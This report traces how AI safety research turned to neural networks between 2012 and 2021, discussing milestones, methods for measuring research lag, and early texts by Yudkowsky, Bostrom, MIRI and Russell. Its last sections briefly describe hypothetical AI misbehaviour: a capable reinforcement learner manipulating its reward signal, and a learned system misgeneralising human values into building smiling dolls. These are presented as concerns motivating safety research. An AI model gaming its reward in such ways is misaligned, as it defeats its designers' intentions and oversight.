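# How long AI safety research took to turn to deep learning, 2012 to 2021

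## The milestones and the safety field in 2012

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm. This report covers research on the risk of catastrophe if systems more capable than people escape human control or pursue goals that nobody intended. That research began around 2000 at a small institute in the United States, and for more than a decade most of it was philosophy, forecasting and mathematics. Between 2012 and 2020, neural networks, which learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer writes, went from being one of several AI methods to being the main one. Safety researchers turned to neural networks as well, but later, and people still disagree about how long they took and whether that was slow.

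### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes on the result. In many networks, the unit changes a negative result to zero before passing it on. The first layer receives raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last layer gives an answer, such as a score for "leopard".

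A training procedure sets the weights automatically. They start at random values. The procedure runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly in that direction. After millions of these corrections, a network can often handle examples that were not in its training data.

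Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers. Depth is useful because later layers can build on what earlier layers pick out, so a network for photographs may respond to edges in its first layers and to whole objects in its last. The basic idea was decades old by 2012. Computer hardware had since become fast enough to train large, deep networks, according to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of research on existential risk from AI.

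In reinforcement learning there are no right answers to copy. The system acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward. Training aims at the actions that bring the most reward over time. This is hard because the reward for a good move may arrive thousands of steps later. One standard approach, Q-learning, estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The best possible values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

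$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows, $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later reward count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance outcomes. An action is worth the reward it brings now plus the discounted worth of the best action available next. A program can begin with poor estimates and keep correcting each one towards the right-hand side of the equation. A table of values is enough for a small puzzle, but a video game has too many possible screens for a table, so the program has to generalise from the screens it has encountered to those it hasn't. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network of many layers to do this.

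### Six results, 2012 to 2020

Six results mark the rise of deep learning, and any of them could serve as the point from which to count a delay.

| Milestone | Dates | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Contest results 8–13 October 2012; paper December 2012 | A deep network could recognise objects in photographs with far fewer errors than the best hand-designed methods. |
| DQN | Preprint 19 December 2013; *Nature* paper 25 February 2015 | One network design could learn to play several video games from the pixels and the score alone. |
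| AlphaGo | *Nature* paper 27 January 2016; match against Lee Sedol 9–15 March 2016 | Deep networks combined with search could beat one of the world's best players at Go. |
| Transformer | 12 June 2017 | A new network design translated better than its predecessors and trained faster. |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | A network trained only to predict text could attempt tasks for which it had no specific training. |
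| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | A network of the same kind, over 100 times larger, could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its input. |

AlexNet takes its name from Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. They entered it, under the team name SuperVision, in an annual contest in which programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories matched the main object in a photograph. ImageNet (2012), which ran the contest, listed error rates of 15.3% for SuperVision and 26.2% for the next team. SuperVision's best entry used extra training images, but its entry without them still had an error rate of only 16.4%. AlexNet had 60 million weights and took about a week to train on two graphics processors. The rival teams mostly fed hand-designed descriptions of colour and local texture into much simpler classifiers.

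According to ImageNet's timetable, 30 September 2012, the date often given for AlexNet's win, was the deadline for entries. Participants received preliminary results on 8 October, the results were discussed at a workshop in Florence on 12 October, and the organisers released them in full on 13 October. A difference of two weeks hardly matters when measuring a delay of years.

The next year, deep learning moved from recognising pictures to choosing actions. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind, a London company, presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that estimates the values in the Bellman equation. They tested it on seven Atari games from around 1980. The network learned to play from the screen image and the score, without being given the rules. With the same design and settings for every game, it outperformed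 all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

Their paper also shows how unfashionable it had been to combine reinforcement learning with neural networks. A neural network had learned to play backgammon superbly two decades earlier, but attempts to repeat this in chess and Go went less well, and researchers found that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its estimates grew without limit instead of settling. Most of the field then moved to linear methods, which had better mathematical guarantees. Mnih and colleagues reduced the problem by storing the program's past experience and training on random samples of it, so that the network did not learn from long runs of nearly identical screens. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as a major step for reinforcement learning, one year after AlexNet had been one for learning from labelled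 examples. Many people outside the field probably first heard of DQN in February 2015, when the *Nature* version came out fourteen months after the preprint and Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) presented it to a general audience in *From Pixels to Actions*.

Go had been hard for computers because the number of possible positions is enormous and it is hard to tell who is ahead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, a program that used one kind of network to judge positions and another to propose moves. AFP's *Game over?* (2016), published the same day as the paper, quoted Lee Sedol as saying he had heard that AlphaGo was surprisingly strong but was confident that he could win at least this time. He lost their match in Seoul that March by four games to one.

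The transformer attracted less notice outside the profession. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) presented it as an advance in machine translation. Earlier translation networks generally worked through a sentence in order. The transformer relies on "attention", a calculation of how much each word in a passage should contribute to the representation of every other word, and it can do this for all the words at once. That made training faster and easier to spread over many processors, which made much larger networks practical. In June 2017 the evidence for the design was its results on two translation benchmarks, and its relevance to the control of advanced AI would have been hard to foresee.

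GPT-2 and GPT-3, both from the company OpenAI, are transformers that learned to predict the next piece of text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reported that the larger network could take on a new task from a few worked examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Later descriptions differ on how much of this ability GPT-2 already had. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says GPT-2 demonstrated the potential of using one language model for many tasks without further training. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, also credits GPT-2 with some of this ability. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, calls it "mostly absent" in GPT-2. If general-purpose ability was the signal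 that safety researchers should have acted on, it therefore came either with GPT-2 or with GPT-3 fifteen months later, depending on which description is right.

### The AI risk community

When the ImageNet results came out, only a small circle of people worked on the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Their oldest organization was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, had founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to build a safe advanced AI, but later concentrated on the dangers of an unsafe one. By April 2013 it had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term prospects, including AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge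 was just starting in 2012. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, also lists the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as the two main funders in these years. It describes the circle as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement for improving human beings through technology.

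These histories don't include a headcount for 2012, but MIRI's own account gives an idea of the scale. MIRI (2013) named two staff researchers, Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman, and described a first research workshop in November 2012 with four participants and a second in April 2013 with twelve. MIRI expected further workshops to cost about $5,000 each and was unsure whether it could afford to hire more mathematicians. The audience was much larger, since MIRI's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, had reached thousands of people. Including FHI's researchers, probably a few dozen people at most did this research for a living in 2012.

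Some of their work explained the existing arguments to newcomers, and some was strategy work on how AI might develop and what people could usefully do beforehand. The technical work was called "Friendly AI" research, and it aimed to design an AI that could improve itself repeatedly while keeping humane values. Burden et al. describe the whole approach as a product of decision theory and Bayesian reasoning, the use of probability to update beliefs. Researchers typically studied an idealised agent that picks the action with the highest expected value. Burden et al. point out that AI research as a whole had moved the same way in the 2000s, so the safety researchers' approach matched that of the wider field.

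One of MIRI's favourite problems concerned an AI system that will rewrite itself only after proving that its successor is safe. The successor will also act on proofs, so the original has to trust whatever the successor may prove. But a theorem of the logician Martin Löb shows that a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove, as a general rule, that whatever it proves is true. The original therefore cannot prove that a successor with equally strong reasoning is trustworthy. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. It arises for any system that reasons by formal proof, however engineers build it. Whether a trained neural network would ever be such a system is a separate question. Work in this style later became known as agent foundations.

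In April 2013, after three months of planning with advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and shift its research further towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had already handed the Summit to another organisation. It doubted that more publicity would achieve much, and thought that FHI and CSER could do outreach better because they had the prestige of Oxford and Cambridge.

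The case for mathematics was largely practical. Few people could contribute to strategy research, and those who could were hard to hire. Strategy papers also rested on assumptions that many academics rejected, whereas a mathematician could work on a well-posed problem without sharing MIRI's worries. MIRI received comments from the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers within hours of posting a draft result. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that mathematics gained academic attention much faster than philosophy or forecasting did. A year later, MIRI (2014) reported that it was more confident in the plan and intended to cut outreach again and spend more on technical work.

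MIRI's announcement of April 2013, six months after AlexNet's win, does not mention neural networks. The omission is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem, because the post was about how a small charity should spend its year and discussed no technique for building AI. But the post does show that MIRI hoped to recruit mathematicians, since it asked readers to send them.

### The dispute over the delay

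On one view, these researchers missed the central technology of their own subject for years, even though their purpose was to think about advanced AI before it arrived. From late 2012, evidence grew that neural networks could do what older methods could not. By the end of 2013 there was a working system that learned by trial and error to maximise a reward, which is close to the kind of agent that writers on AI risk had warned about. Yet the only institute devoted to the technical problem spent 2013 and 2014 expanding its work on logic. People who take this view say that, as a result, experiments were never run and safety researchers had little to say for years to the engineers who were building the systems. Burden et al. do not make this accusation, but part of their history supports it. They describe the work before 2014 as largely theoretical, and they credit deep learning with showing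 what advanced AI could look like and so prompting more experimental research.

Others reply that the turn came about as early as anyone could reasonably have expected. Even most of the leading computer vision teams entered the 2012 ImageNet contest with hand-designed features. AlexNet classified photographs and had no goals. DQN's inventors wrote in 2013 that most reinforcement learning had been using linear methods. As late as January 2016, Lee Sedol expected to win his upcoming match against AlphaGo. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential list of research problems framed around machine learning, came out that year. This looks slow given that AlexNet had appeared four years earlier, but it was early relative to the language models that now dominate AI, since the transformer came a year later and GPT-2 three years later.

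Another defence is that the field was not late at all. If the danger lies in what any sufficiently capable agent would do, a change in the engineering is no reason to change the research. Bostrom had deliberately defined superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, without reference to how anyone might build it. MIRI (2016) still described its purpose as a more formal understanding of smarter-than-human systems and what their safety requires.

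This defence depends on the early work having been as independent of method as its authors intended, which is open to question. The work assumed that the machines would behave like agents maximising expected value. Burden et al. observe that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave that way, and they leave open whether advanced AI would. They also grant that reinforcement learning systems learn to maximise expected reward. DQN can therefore be taken either as a sign that the old theory fitted the new machines or as a reason to have started experimenting on them in 2013.

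## How a delay in research focus can be defined and measured

Critics of the safety researchers can start the clock at AlexNet, their defenders can start it at AlphaGo or GPT-2, and both sides will do the arithmetic correctly. A lag is just a subtraction:

$$L = t_{\text{response}} - t_{\text{milestone}}$$

The lag cannot be measured until someone chooses its start and end dates. A claim such as "safety research was four years late" is incomplete unless it gives both.

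Medical researchers have also had to decide where a delay starts and ends. They often say that evidence takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. *How long does biomedical research take?* points out that three separate estimates arrived at 17 years while measuring different, partly overlapping stretches of the process. One ran from original research to use in practice. Another followed research on newborn care back through generations of papers. The third ran from a drug's discovery to its sale, and 17 years was the top of its range. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such lags, listed where each lag started and stopped, and concluded that few of the papers were comparable.

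The choice of lag can change an assessment of research. Heart disease research in Britain had an estimated yearly return from better health of 9%, assuming a lag of 17 years. The estimate was 13% with a lag of 10 years and 6% with a lag of 25 years.

### One response, several lags

The measured delay depends heavily on the starting point, as two events from the safety field show. The Future of Life Institute, a charity founded the year before, announced its first AI safety grants on 1 July 2015, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared as a preprint on 21 June 2016. Both dates come from the *Timeline of AI safety*. The table gives the rounded lag in months from several possible starting points to each event.

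| Starting point | To the grants | To *Concrete Problems* |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, contest deadline (30 September 2012) | 33 | 45 |
| AlexNet, full results (13 October 2012) | 33 | 44 |
| DQN, preprint (19 December 2013) | 18 | 30 |
| DQN, *Nature* paper (25 February 2015) | 4 | 16 |
| AlphaGo, start of the match (9 March 2016) | −8 | 3 |
| Transformer (12 June 2017) | −23 | −12 |

So the same paper came almost four years after one milestone, three months after another and a year before a third. Choosing between DQN's preprint and its *Nature* paper changes the measured lag by fourteen months, even though both describe the same program.

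The end date is also a choice. The institute announced the grants in July and paid them out in September, and the first papers from the research they funded came later. Anyone who wants to know when safety researchers first worked on neural networks would also have to check what each grant was for.

One way to choose a starting point is to ask when the new technology became useful to the people being studied. The economist Zvi Griliches faced this question when he studied how American farmers adopted hybrid corn, a higher-yielding type of seed. Farmers in the South planted it years after farmers in Iowa. Much of that delay was in the supply of seed, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reported that superior hybrids reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s and that good ones began to appear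 in the South only in the mid-1940s.

Defenders of the safety researchers can similarly argue that, because AlexNet had no goals, the researchers had nothing suitable to study until DQN or even later. This is reasonable, but it can justify any delay if they date suitability from when people started. Griliches ran that risk, because he treated the year when an area planted 10% of its corn with hybrids as the year when good seed became available there. He could check this against field trials showing when hybrids first clearly outyielded the old varieties, and the two sets of dates put the areas in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). Safety research has no equivalent of a yield trial, so a defender who measures the delay from DQN or GPT-3 should say what a researcher could do with that system that was impossible with an earlier one.

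### A lag does not identify a cause

None of the numbers in the table shows that a milestone caused a response. In the 33 months between AlexNet and the grants, Google bought DeepMind (January 2014) and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out (summer 2014). In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that Nate Soares of MIRI later called the turning point in academic attention to AI risk. Elon Musk then gave the $10 million that paid for the grants. The book, the conference and the money might have produced a round of grants even if neural networks had made no progress. The 33-month gap is also consistent with AlexNet having mattered indirectly, by making people readier to take the book seriously.

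The three months between AlphaGo's match and *Concrete Problems* have the opposite weakness, because the six people who wrote the paper may well have begun before the match. OpenAI, where several of them later worked on safety, had been announced in December 2015.

The subtraction also gives a positive number for any earlier event, relevant or not. Bill Gates expressed concern about superintelligence in an online question session on 28 January 2015, five months before the grants. That interval is not evidence that Gates caused them. A historian arguing for a cause would want more direct evidence, such as a dated draft, a proposal that cites the milestone, or a researcher's explanation from the time of why they changed direction.

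### Onset and share

Even with a milestone fixed, "the field responded" can mean that somebody did or that most people did. An onset measure stops the clock at the first response of a chosen kind. If $m$ is the year of the milestone and $N(t)$ is the number of safety projects on neural networks in year $t$, then

$$L_{\text{onset}} = \min\{\,t \ge m : N(t) \ge 1\,\} - m$$

This is the number of years until the first such project. A share measure needs the total number of safety projects, $T(t)$, as well. It stops the clock when projects on neural networks reach a stated fraction $q$ of the total:

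$$L_q = \min\left\{\,t \ge m : \frac{N(t)}{T(t)} \ge q\,\right\} - m$$

With $q = 0.5$, the delay is the number of years until half the field's projects are about neural networks. A hypothetical field shows how far the two can differ.

| Years after milestone | All safety projects | On neural networks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
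| 5 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 6 | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 7 | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 8 | 50 | 31 | 62% |

The onset lag here is two years and the half-share lag is seven. Both come from the same records, so a critic could accurately cite seven years and a defender two.

The onset lag depends entirely on the single project in year 2. If that project had left no record, or if a stricter reader decided that it wasn't about neural networks, the onset lag would double to four years. The half-share lag would stay at seven years, but it depends on counting all the other projects correctly. If someone found five more projects on logic in year 7, the share would fall from 55% to 49%, and the lag would grow to eight years even though the work on neural networks hadn't changed.

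Onset also depends on the size of the field. Biologists face the same problem when they study seasonal events such as bird migration. In *Ten best practices for effective phenological research*, Primack, Gallinat and colleagues (2023) warn that the date of the first arrival depends on the size of the population and how hard people look. If a population shrinks, its first bird may arrive later even though the average bird is arriving earlier. Primack and colleagues recommend using the peak of the season instead.

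The same thing happens with researchers. Suppose that each member of a field has an independent chance $p$ of starting a project on neural networks in a given year. In a field of $n$ people, the chance of at least one such project is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each of ten people has a 5% chance ($p$) of starting a project in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 40%, and the average wait for a first project is two and a half years. With 100 such people, the chance rises to 99%. It is also 99% in a field of 5,000 people who each have only a 0.1% chance. A field as small as AI risk research was in 2012 could therefore easily have started late by chance, while a large field could have started at once even if almost all its members ignored the subject.

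Share measures hold up better here, but one threshold still leaves out much of the story. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, described each area's adoption with an S-shaped curve, the logistic, which has an origin, a slope and a ceiling. In one common form,

$$S(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-b(t-c)}}$$

where $S$ is the share that has changed over, $K$ is the ceiling, $b$ is the slope and $c$ is the year when the share reaches half its ceiling. On the scale that Griliches used, a slope of 1 meant that hybrid corn went from 12% to 88% of an area's corn in four years, and a slope of 0.5 meant eight years. If the ceiling is 100%, the time from a 10% share to a 50% share is about $2.2/b$ years. Two fields that start together can therefore reach the halfway mark more than two years apart if one has half the slope of the other.

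In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrid corn levelled off at roughly 30% to 60% of the acreage because it wasn't profitable on poor land. Where this ceiling was below half, the half-share lag would be undefined, even though the farmers had made no mistake. Safety research also has a ceiling below 100% if some questions about idealised agents are worth studying whatever engineers build. A long wait for a high share could then reflect a sensible division of labour, so a critic who uses a share measure needs some view of what the right share was.

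### The relative lag

Comparing safety research with mainstream AI removes one of these choices. The relative lag is

$$R = L_{\text{safety}} - L_{\text{AI}}$$

with both lags counted from the same milestone by the same measure. Writing out the subtraction shows why this helps:

$$R = (t_{\text{safety}} - m) - (t_{\text{AI}} - m) = t_{\text{safety}} - t_{\text{AI}}$$

The milestone drops out. If half of mainstream AI research concerned neural networks by some date, and half of safety research did so two years later, the relative lag is two years whether one starts from AlexNet or DQN. People who disagree about which result should have woken the safety researchers can still agree on this number. (The milestone matters again if it defines the response, for instance if the question is when each field took up transformers in particular.)

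The relative lag is subject to the errors in both its parts. It is particularly unreliable as a measure of onset, because mainstream AI had far more people and so would probably have had its first project sooner even if both fields had been equally interested. It also treats mainstream AI's timing as the standard for promptness. A critic could say that merely keeping pace was already a failure for a field meant to think ahead. A defender could answer that a small field with no laboratories had good reason to wait until the engineers had settled on a method.

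### Entry and conversion

A field's share of work on neural networks can rise without anyone changing their mind. Take a field of 20 researchers, 2 of whom (10%) study neural networks. Over the next four years 30 people join, and 27 of them study neural networks. Nobody leaves and nobody changes subject. The share is now

$$\frac{2 + 27}{20 + 30} = \frac{29}{50} = 58\%$$

The delay is over by the half-share measure, even though all 18 of the original researchers who worked on something else are still working on it. The share rose entirely through entry, as new researchers joined the field. Conversion could produce almost the same share in a field that stayed at 20 people. If 10 of those 18 switched to neural networks, the total would be 12 out of 20, or 60%. Departures can also change the share. If 10 of the 18 left and nobody joined, it would double to 20%.

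A charge of lateness usually concerns conversion, since the claim is that particular people should have changed their work and didn't. In the example of pure entry, a share measure would suggest that those people changed their work after four years, when they never did. A historian has to follow named individuals from year to year, because yearly totals of papers can't distinguish conversion from entry.

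Researchers who study culture face the same question on a larger scale. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* contrasts societies in which each generation forms its views early and keeps them with societies in which people of all ages revise their views. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* splits changes in 200 book topics into the effects of authors arriving, authors leaving and individual authors changing. In tests on simulated data, this method attributed most of the change to individual authors changing when a disruptive event drove it, and to authors arriving when generations drove it.

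A milestone such as AlexNet can change a field's focus through entry as well as conversion, if it persuades a student to take up safety research on neural networks instead of something else. Looking only for conversion could therefore miss part of its effect. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* concludes that change through new generations must be slower than change through learning from other people. That holds for whole populations, where replacement takes decades. But a field of a few dozen people can double within a couple of years, so entry may well change it faster than conversion does.

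Conversion can also be partial. Griliches noted that almost no farmer planted hybrid seed on all his corn land the first time he tried it. A researcher may likewise run one experiment on a neural network and spend the rest of the year on logic. Counting the people who have ever tried the new subject therefore gives an earlier date for the shift than counting hours of work.

### Gaps in the records

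All these measures depend on records, and several of the most convenient records of safety research start late. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the yearly reviews of the field's publications began in December 2016, a database of its people and organisations in October 2017, and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, in 2018. If half the posts in a forum's first month concern neural networks, the field had reached that share by then, and possibly years earlier. MIRI opened a forum in November 2014, but it was for research on agent foundations, so its posts would make the field look more uniform than it was. The timeline lists most grants from one large funder but only the more notable commentary after 2000. It could easily omit an obscure early proposal to study neural networks, which would make the onset look later than it was.

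Publication adds a further delay. In one paper that Morris and colleagues reviewed, AIDS trials took a median of 1.4 years to go from completion to submission and another 0.8 years to go from submission to publication. Computer scientists can avoid much of this delay by posting preprints, but the practice became more common during the years in question. Sutton and Gong (2017) checked papers from 63 leading computer science conferences against arXiv, the main preprint server, and found that the share with a copy there had grown from 1% to 23% in ten years. A raw count of preprints would therefore rise even if the amount of research stayed the same.

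Posting habits also differed between neighbouring specialities. In 2017, 65% of the papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had a copy on the server, compared with 25% at AAAI, a broader AI conference. If a field published equally at both, 72% of its conference papers on the server would come from ICML. A search of the server could therefore exaggerate the share of safety work on neural networks, since machine learning researchers were more likely both to use them and to post their papers.

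Software for collecting papers can also introduce errors. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), a statistical survey, at first found that the field's preprints had become less frequent in recent years. The decline was spurious, and the published data were later corrected.

Keyword searches can miscount research because researchers rename their subjects. MIRI called its technical work "Friendly AI" in 2013, so a search for the later term "alignment" would miss much of it. The same search would also return papers on machine translation, where "alignment" means matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation. Even within AI safety, the term can be broad. *Researching Alignment Research* defines alignment research as the study of how to ensure that AI benefits humanity, which could include a good deal of work on fairness or medicine. A search for "neural network" can miss relevant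 papers because authors stop using the phrase once everyone takes it for granted. A 2021 paper about a language model may never use it.

The length of the delay also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Suppose the AI risk community has 20 researchers and 4 of them study neural networks, a share of 20%. Another 30 people at universities and companies study how neural networks fail, without any particular interest in catastrophe. If they count, the share is 34 out of 50, or 68%, and a delay measured until the share reaches half ended some time ago. The narrow definition is suited to criticism of the AI risk community, while the wide one is suited to asking whether anyone was doing the work.

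## What AI risk writing said about neural networks, 2012 to 2015

Books and reports have fixed publication dates, which makes them easier to use as evidence than posts on a forum that opened in 2018. The four texts from 2013 to 2015 that matter most here are a report by Yudkowsky, a book by Bostrom, MIRI's research agenda, and a list of research priorities that accompanied an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. They differ widely in how much they discuss neural networks.

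Searching these texts for the words "neural network" would give too crude a picture. An author at the time could do any of four things:

1. leave neural networks out
2. mention them as one possible route to advanced AI
3. discuss safety problems specific to systems that learn their behaviour from data
4. propose safety research on neural networks.

Each level represents more engagement than the one before, but authors didn't always reach them in order. MIRI's agenda, for example, discusses the safety problems of learned systems without ever naming neural networks. If the delay is measured up to the first proposed project, only the fourth level counts as a response.

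### Yudkowsky's report, 2013

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how quickly an AI could become more capable by improving itself. MIRI released the report on 29 April 2013, six and a half months after the full ImageNet results. Yudkowsky compared the AI to a nuclear pile, where each neutron leads on average to $k$ more. If $k$ is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first man-made chain reaction, in 1942, $k$ was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. He wanted to know the equivalent of $k$ for an AI, meaning how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

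He chose definitions that would fit any kind of AI. On pages 8 and 9 he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the ability to steer events towards preferred outcomes in many fields without using much computation. On page 10 he counted an AI as improving itself if it rewrote its own code, wrote a successor or earned money to buy more server time. On pages 12 to 14 he summarised his views on AI goals, including that a very capable AI could have almost any goal and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources.

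The first 22 pages, which contain all of this, do not mention artificial neural networks and use the word "neural" only about the brain. Yudkowsky took his evidence about progress in AI from chess. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 on a machine that did 11.8 billion operations a second, and the later Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Chess suited his question because ratings allow a fair comparison over many years. AlexNet was also relevant to his question, because more computing power had made an old method suddenly effective.

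### Bostrom's book, 2014

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014, pp. 9–11) explained that neural networks had become popular again once researchers had a procedure for training several layers. His example was a network that learned to tell submarines, mines and sea life apart by sonar better than human experts, without anyone first working out how to define the categories. He noted that researchers had published more than 150,000 papers on neural networks, which remained an important approach.

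Bostrom presented neural networks mainly as an advance of the 1990s, together with genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly vary them and discard the worst. He added that he did not mean to rank either method above the many others in machine learning. The chapter's main text doesn't use the term "deep learning". On page 17, he still listed recognising objects among the tasks that had proved hard for AI, although he acknowledged a fair amount of progress.

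Bostrom's forecast for Go missed the effect of deep learning. On page 16 of *Superintelligence*, he wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. This was a sensible extrapolation, since the best programs in 2012 played at the level of very strong amateurs and had been improving by about one rank a year. But deep networks sped up progress, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years after the book came out.

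Bostrom had a theoretical reason for treating the choice of method as secondary. He described AI as a search for affordable approximations to the same ideal agent that safety researchers studied, and he set out what it would have to calculate:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid e, a)\, U(w)$$

Here $w$ is a possible world, $e$ is the evidence so far and $U(w)$ is how desirable the agent finds that world. No computer could calculate this sum, because there are too many possible worlds. Bostrom pointed out that even a monitor with a million pixels, each either on or off, has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states. In this framework a neural network is one of many ways to approximate the ideal, and someone studying advanced AI can reason about the ideal without knowing which approximation engineers will choose.

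Bostrom wrote on page 11 that methods differ in how transparent their inner workings are to a human analyst. Neural networks' lack of transparency is now a central worry, but he mentioned transparency as one of several technical differences, along with memory use and processing time. In chapter 12 he discussed how an AI might learn what to value, so he was more interested in learned goals than the first chapter alone would suggest.

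LessWrong members read *Superintelligence* together. According to the notes for the reading group's first session, neural networks and genetic algorithms had replaced symbol-manipulation methods and were widely considered more promising. The community had therefore probably heard of neural networks.

### MIRI's agenda, December 2014

MIRI released its research agenda on 23 December 2014, a year after the DQN preprint, with a short post titled *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), proposed six topics. Four concerned the theory of an ideal reasoner: how it should model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, how it should handle uncertainty about mathematical facts, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself. The other two were how to build an agent that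 lets people correct it and how an agent could learn human values.

Soares and Fallenstein did not mention neural networks or deep learning, but their first example of a dangerous surprise came from an automatic search, the same general kind of process as training. In 2002, two researchers used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit to produce an oscillating signal. The resulting circuit used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant could not have produced this solution. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that good behaviour in tests was not enough, and that people also needed a formal understanding of why a system should behave well.

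They came closest to deep learning on page 9. They observed that it is hard to write a rule that identifies cats in pictures, but that a system can learn to identify them from examples, and that an AI might learn human values the same way. They warned that if the training data labelled scenes of happy people as good and scenes of suffering as bad, the simplest rule that fitted the data might be that humans value human-shaped things that look happy. An AI that learned this rule might build large numbers of smiling mechanical dolls.

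Soares and Fallenstein proposed research on how a system could notice which differences its training data leaves open, such as whether the happy figures are real people, and then ask its operators about them. This safety problem arises in learned systems, and researchers could have studied a simple version with the image classifiers of 2014. Soares and Fallenstein did not suggest such an experiment. They classed computer vision and language processing as fields that people could leave to future AI systems, which would have their own incentives to improve at them (page 10).

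### Russell and the research priorities, 2015

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, was better established in mainstream AI than most people at MIRI or FHI because he had co-written the field's standard textbook. He drew up the Future of Life Institute's list with Daniel Dewey of FHI and Max Tegmark, a physicist and the institute's president. The open letter based on it collected more than 8,000 signatures. *AI Magazine* published the list in 2015 as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, and a preprint of that version followed in February 2016 (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thanked Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, for comments on the original draft.

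The magazine version mentions neural networks in section I.C.1, on proving that a system meets its specification. Russell and his co-authors noted that some people had worked on verifying neural network applications, but that much more work was needed before anyone could be confident that a learning agent would behave as its designers intended in realistic conditions. The three works they cited on neural networks date from 2006 and 2010, before AlexNet.

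They also explained why existing theory offered little help. Statistical learning theory provides guarantees of the form "with high probability, the error rate is below this level", but mostly for simple settings, and even there the number of examples required is usually enormous. One standard bound covers a learner that fits all its training examples. To be sure, except with probability $\delta$, that its error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most $\varepsilon$, it needs

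$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples, where $|H|$ is the number of different rules it could have learned. If each of AlexNet's 60 million weights takes up 32 bits, then $|H|$ is about $2^{1.9 \text{ billion}}$, and an error rate of 10% would require about 13 billion labelled photographs. The actual training set had about 1.2 million. AlexNet worked anyway, for reasons that this bound can't explain.

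Section II.B, on long-term research, comes closer to a proposal. Russell and colleagues asked whether and how a system's learned versions of human concepts would carry over to radically new situations. They wrote that little work existed on this and that both theory and experiments could help. They also warned that a very capable reinforcement learner might try to manipulate its reward signal, and recommended research on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants by watching them act. Russell had been writing about that idea since 1998. Section II.B does not name neural networks, but a student running an experiment on learned concepts in 2015 would probably have used one.

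| Text | Neural networks named | Described as a route to advanced AI | Safety problems of learned systems | Safety work proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
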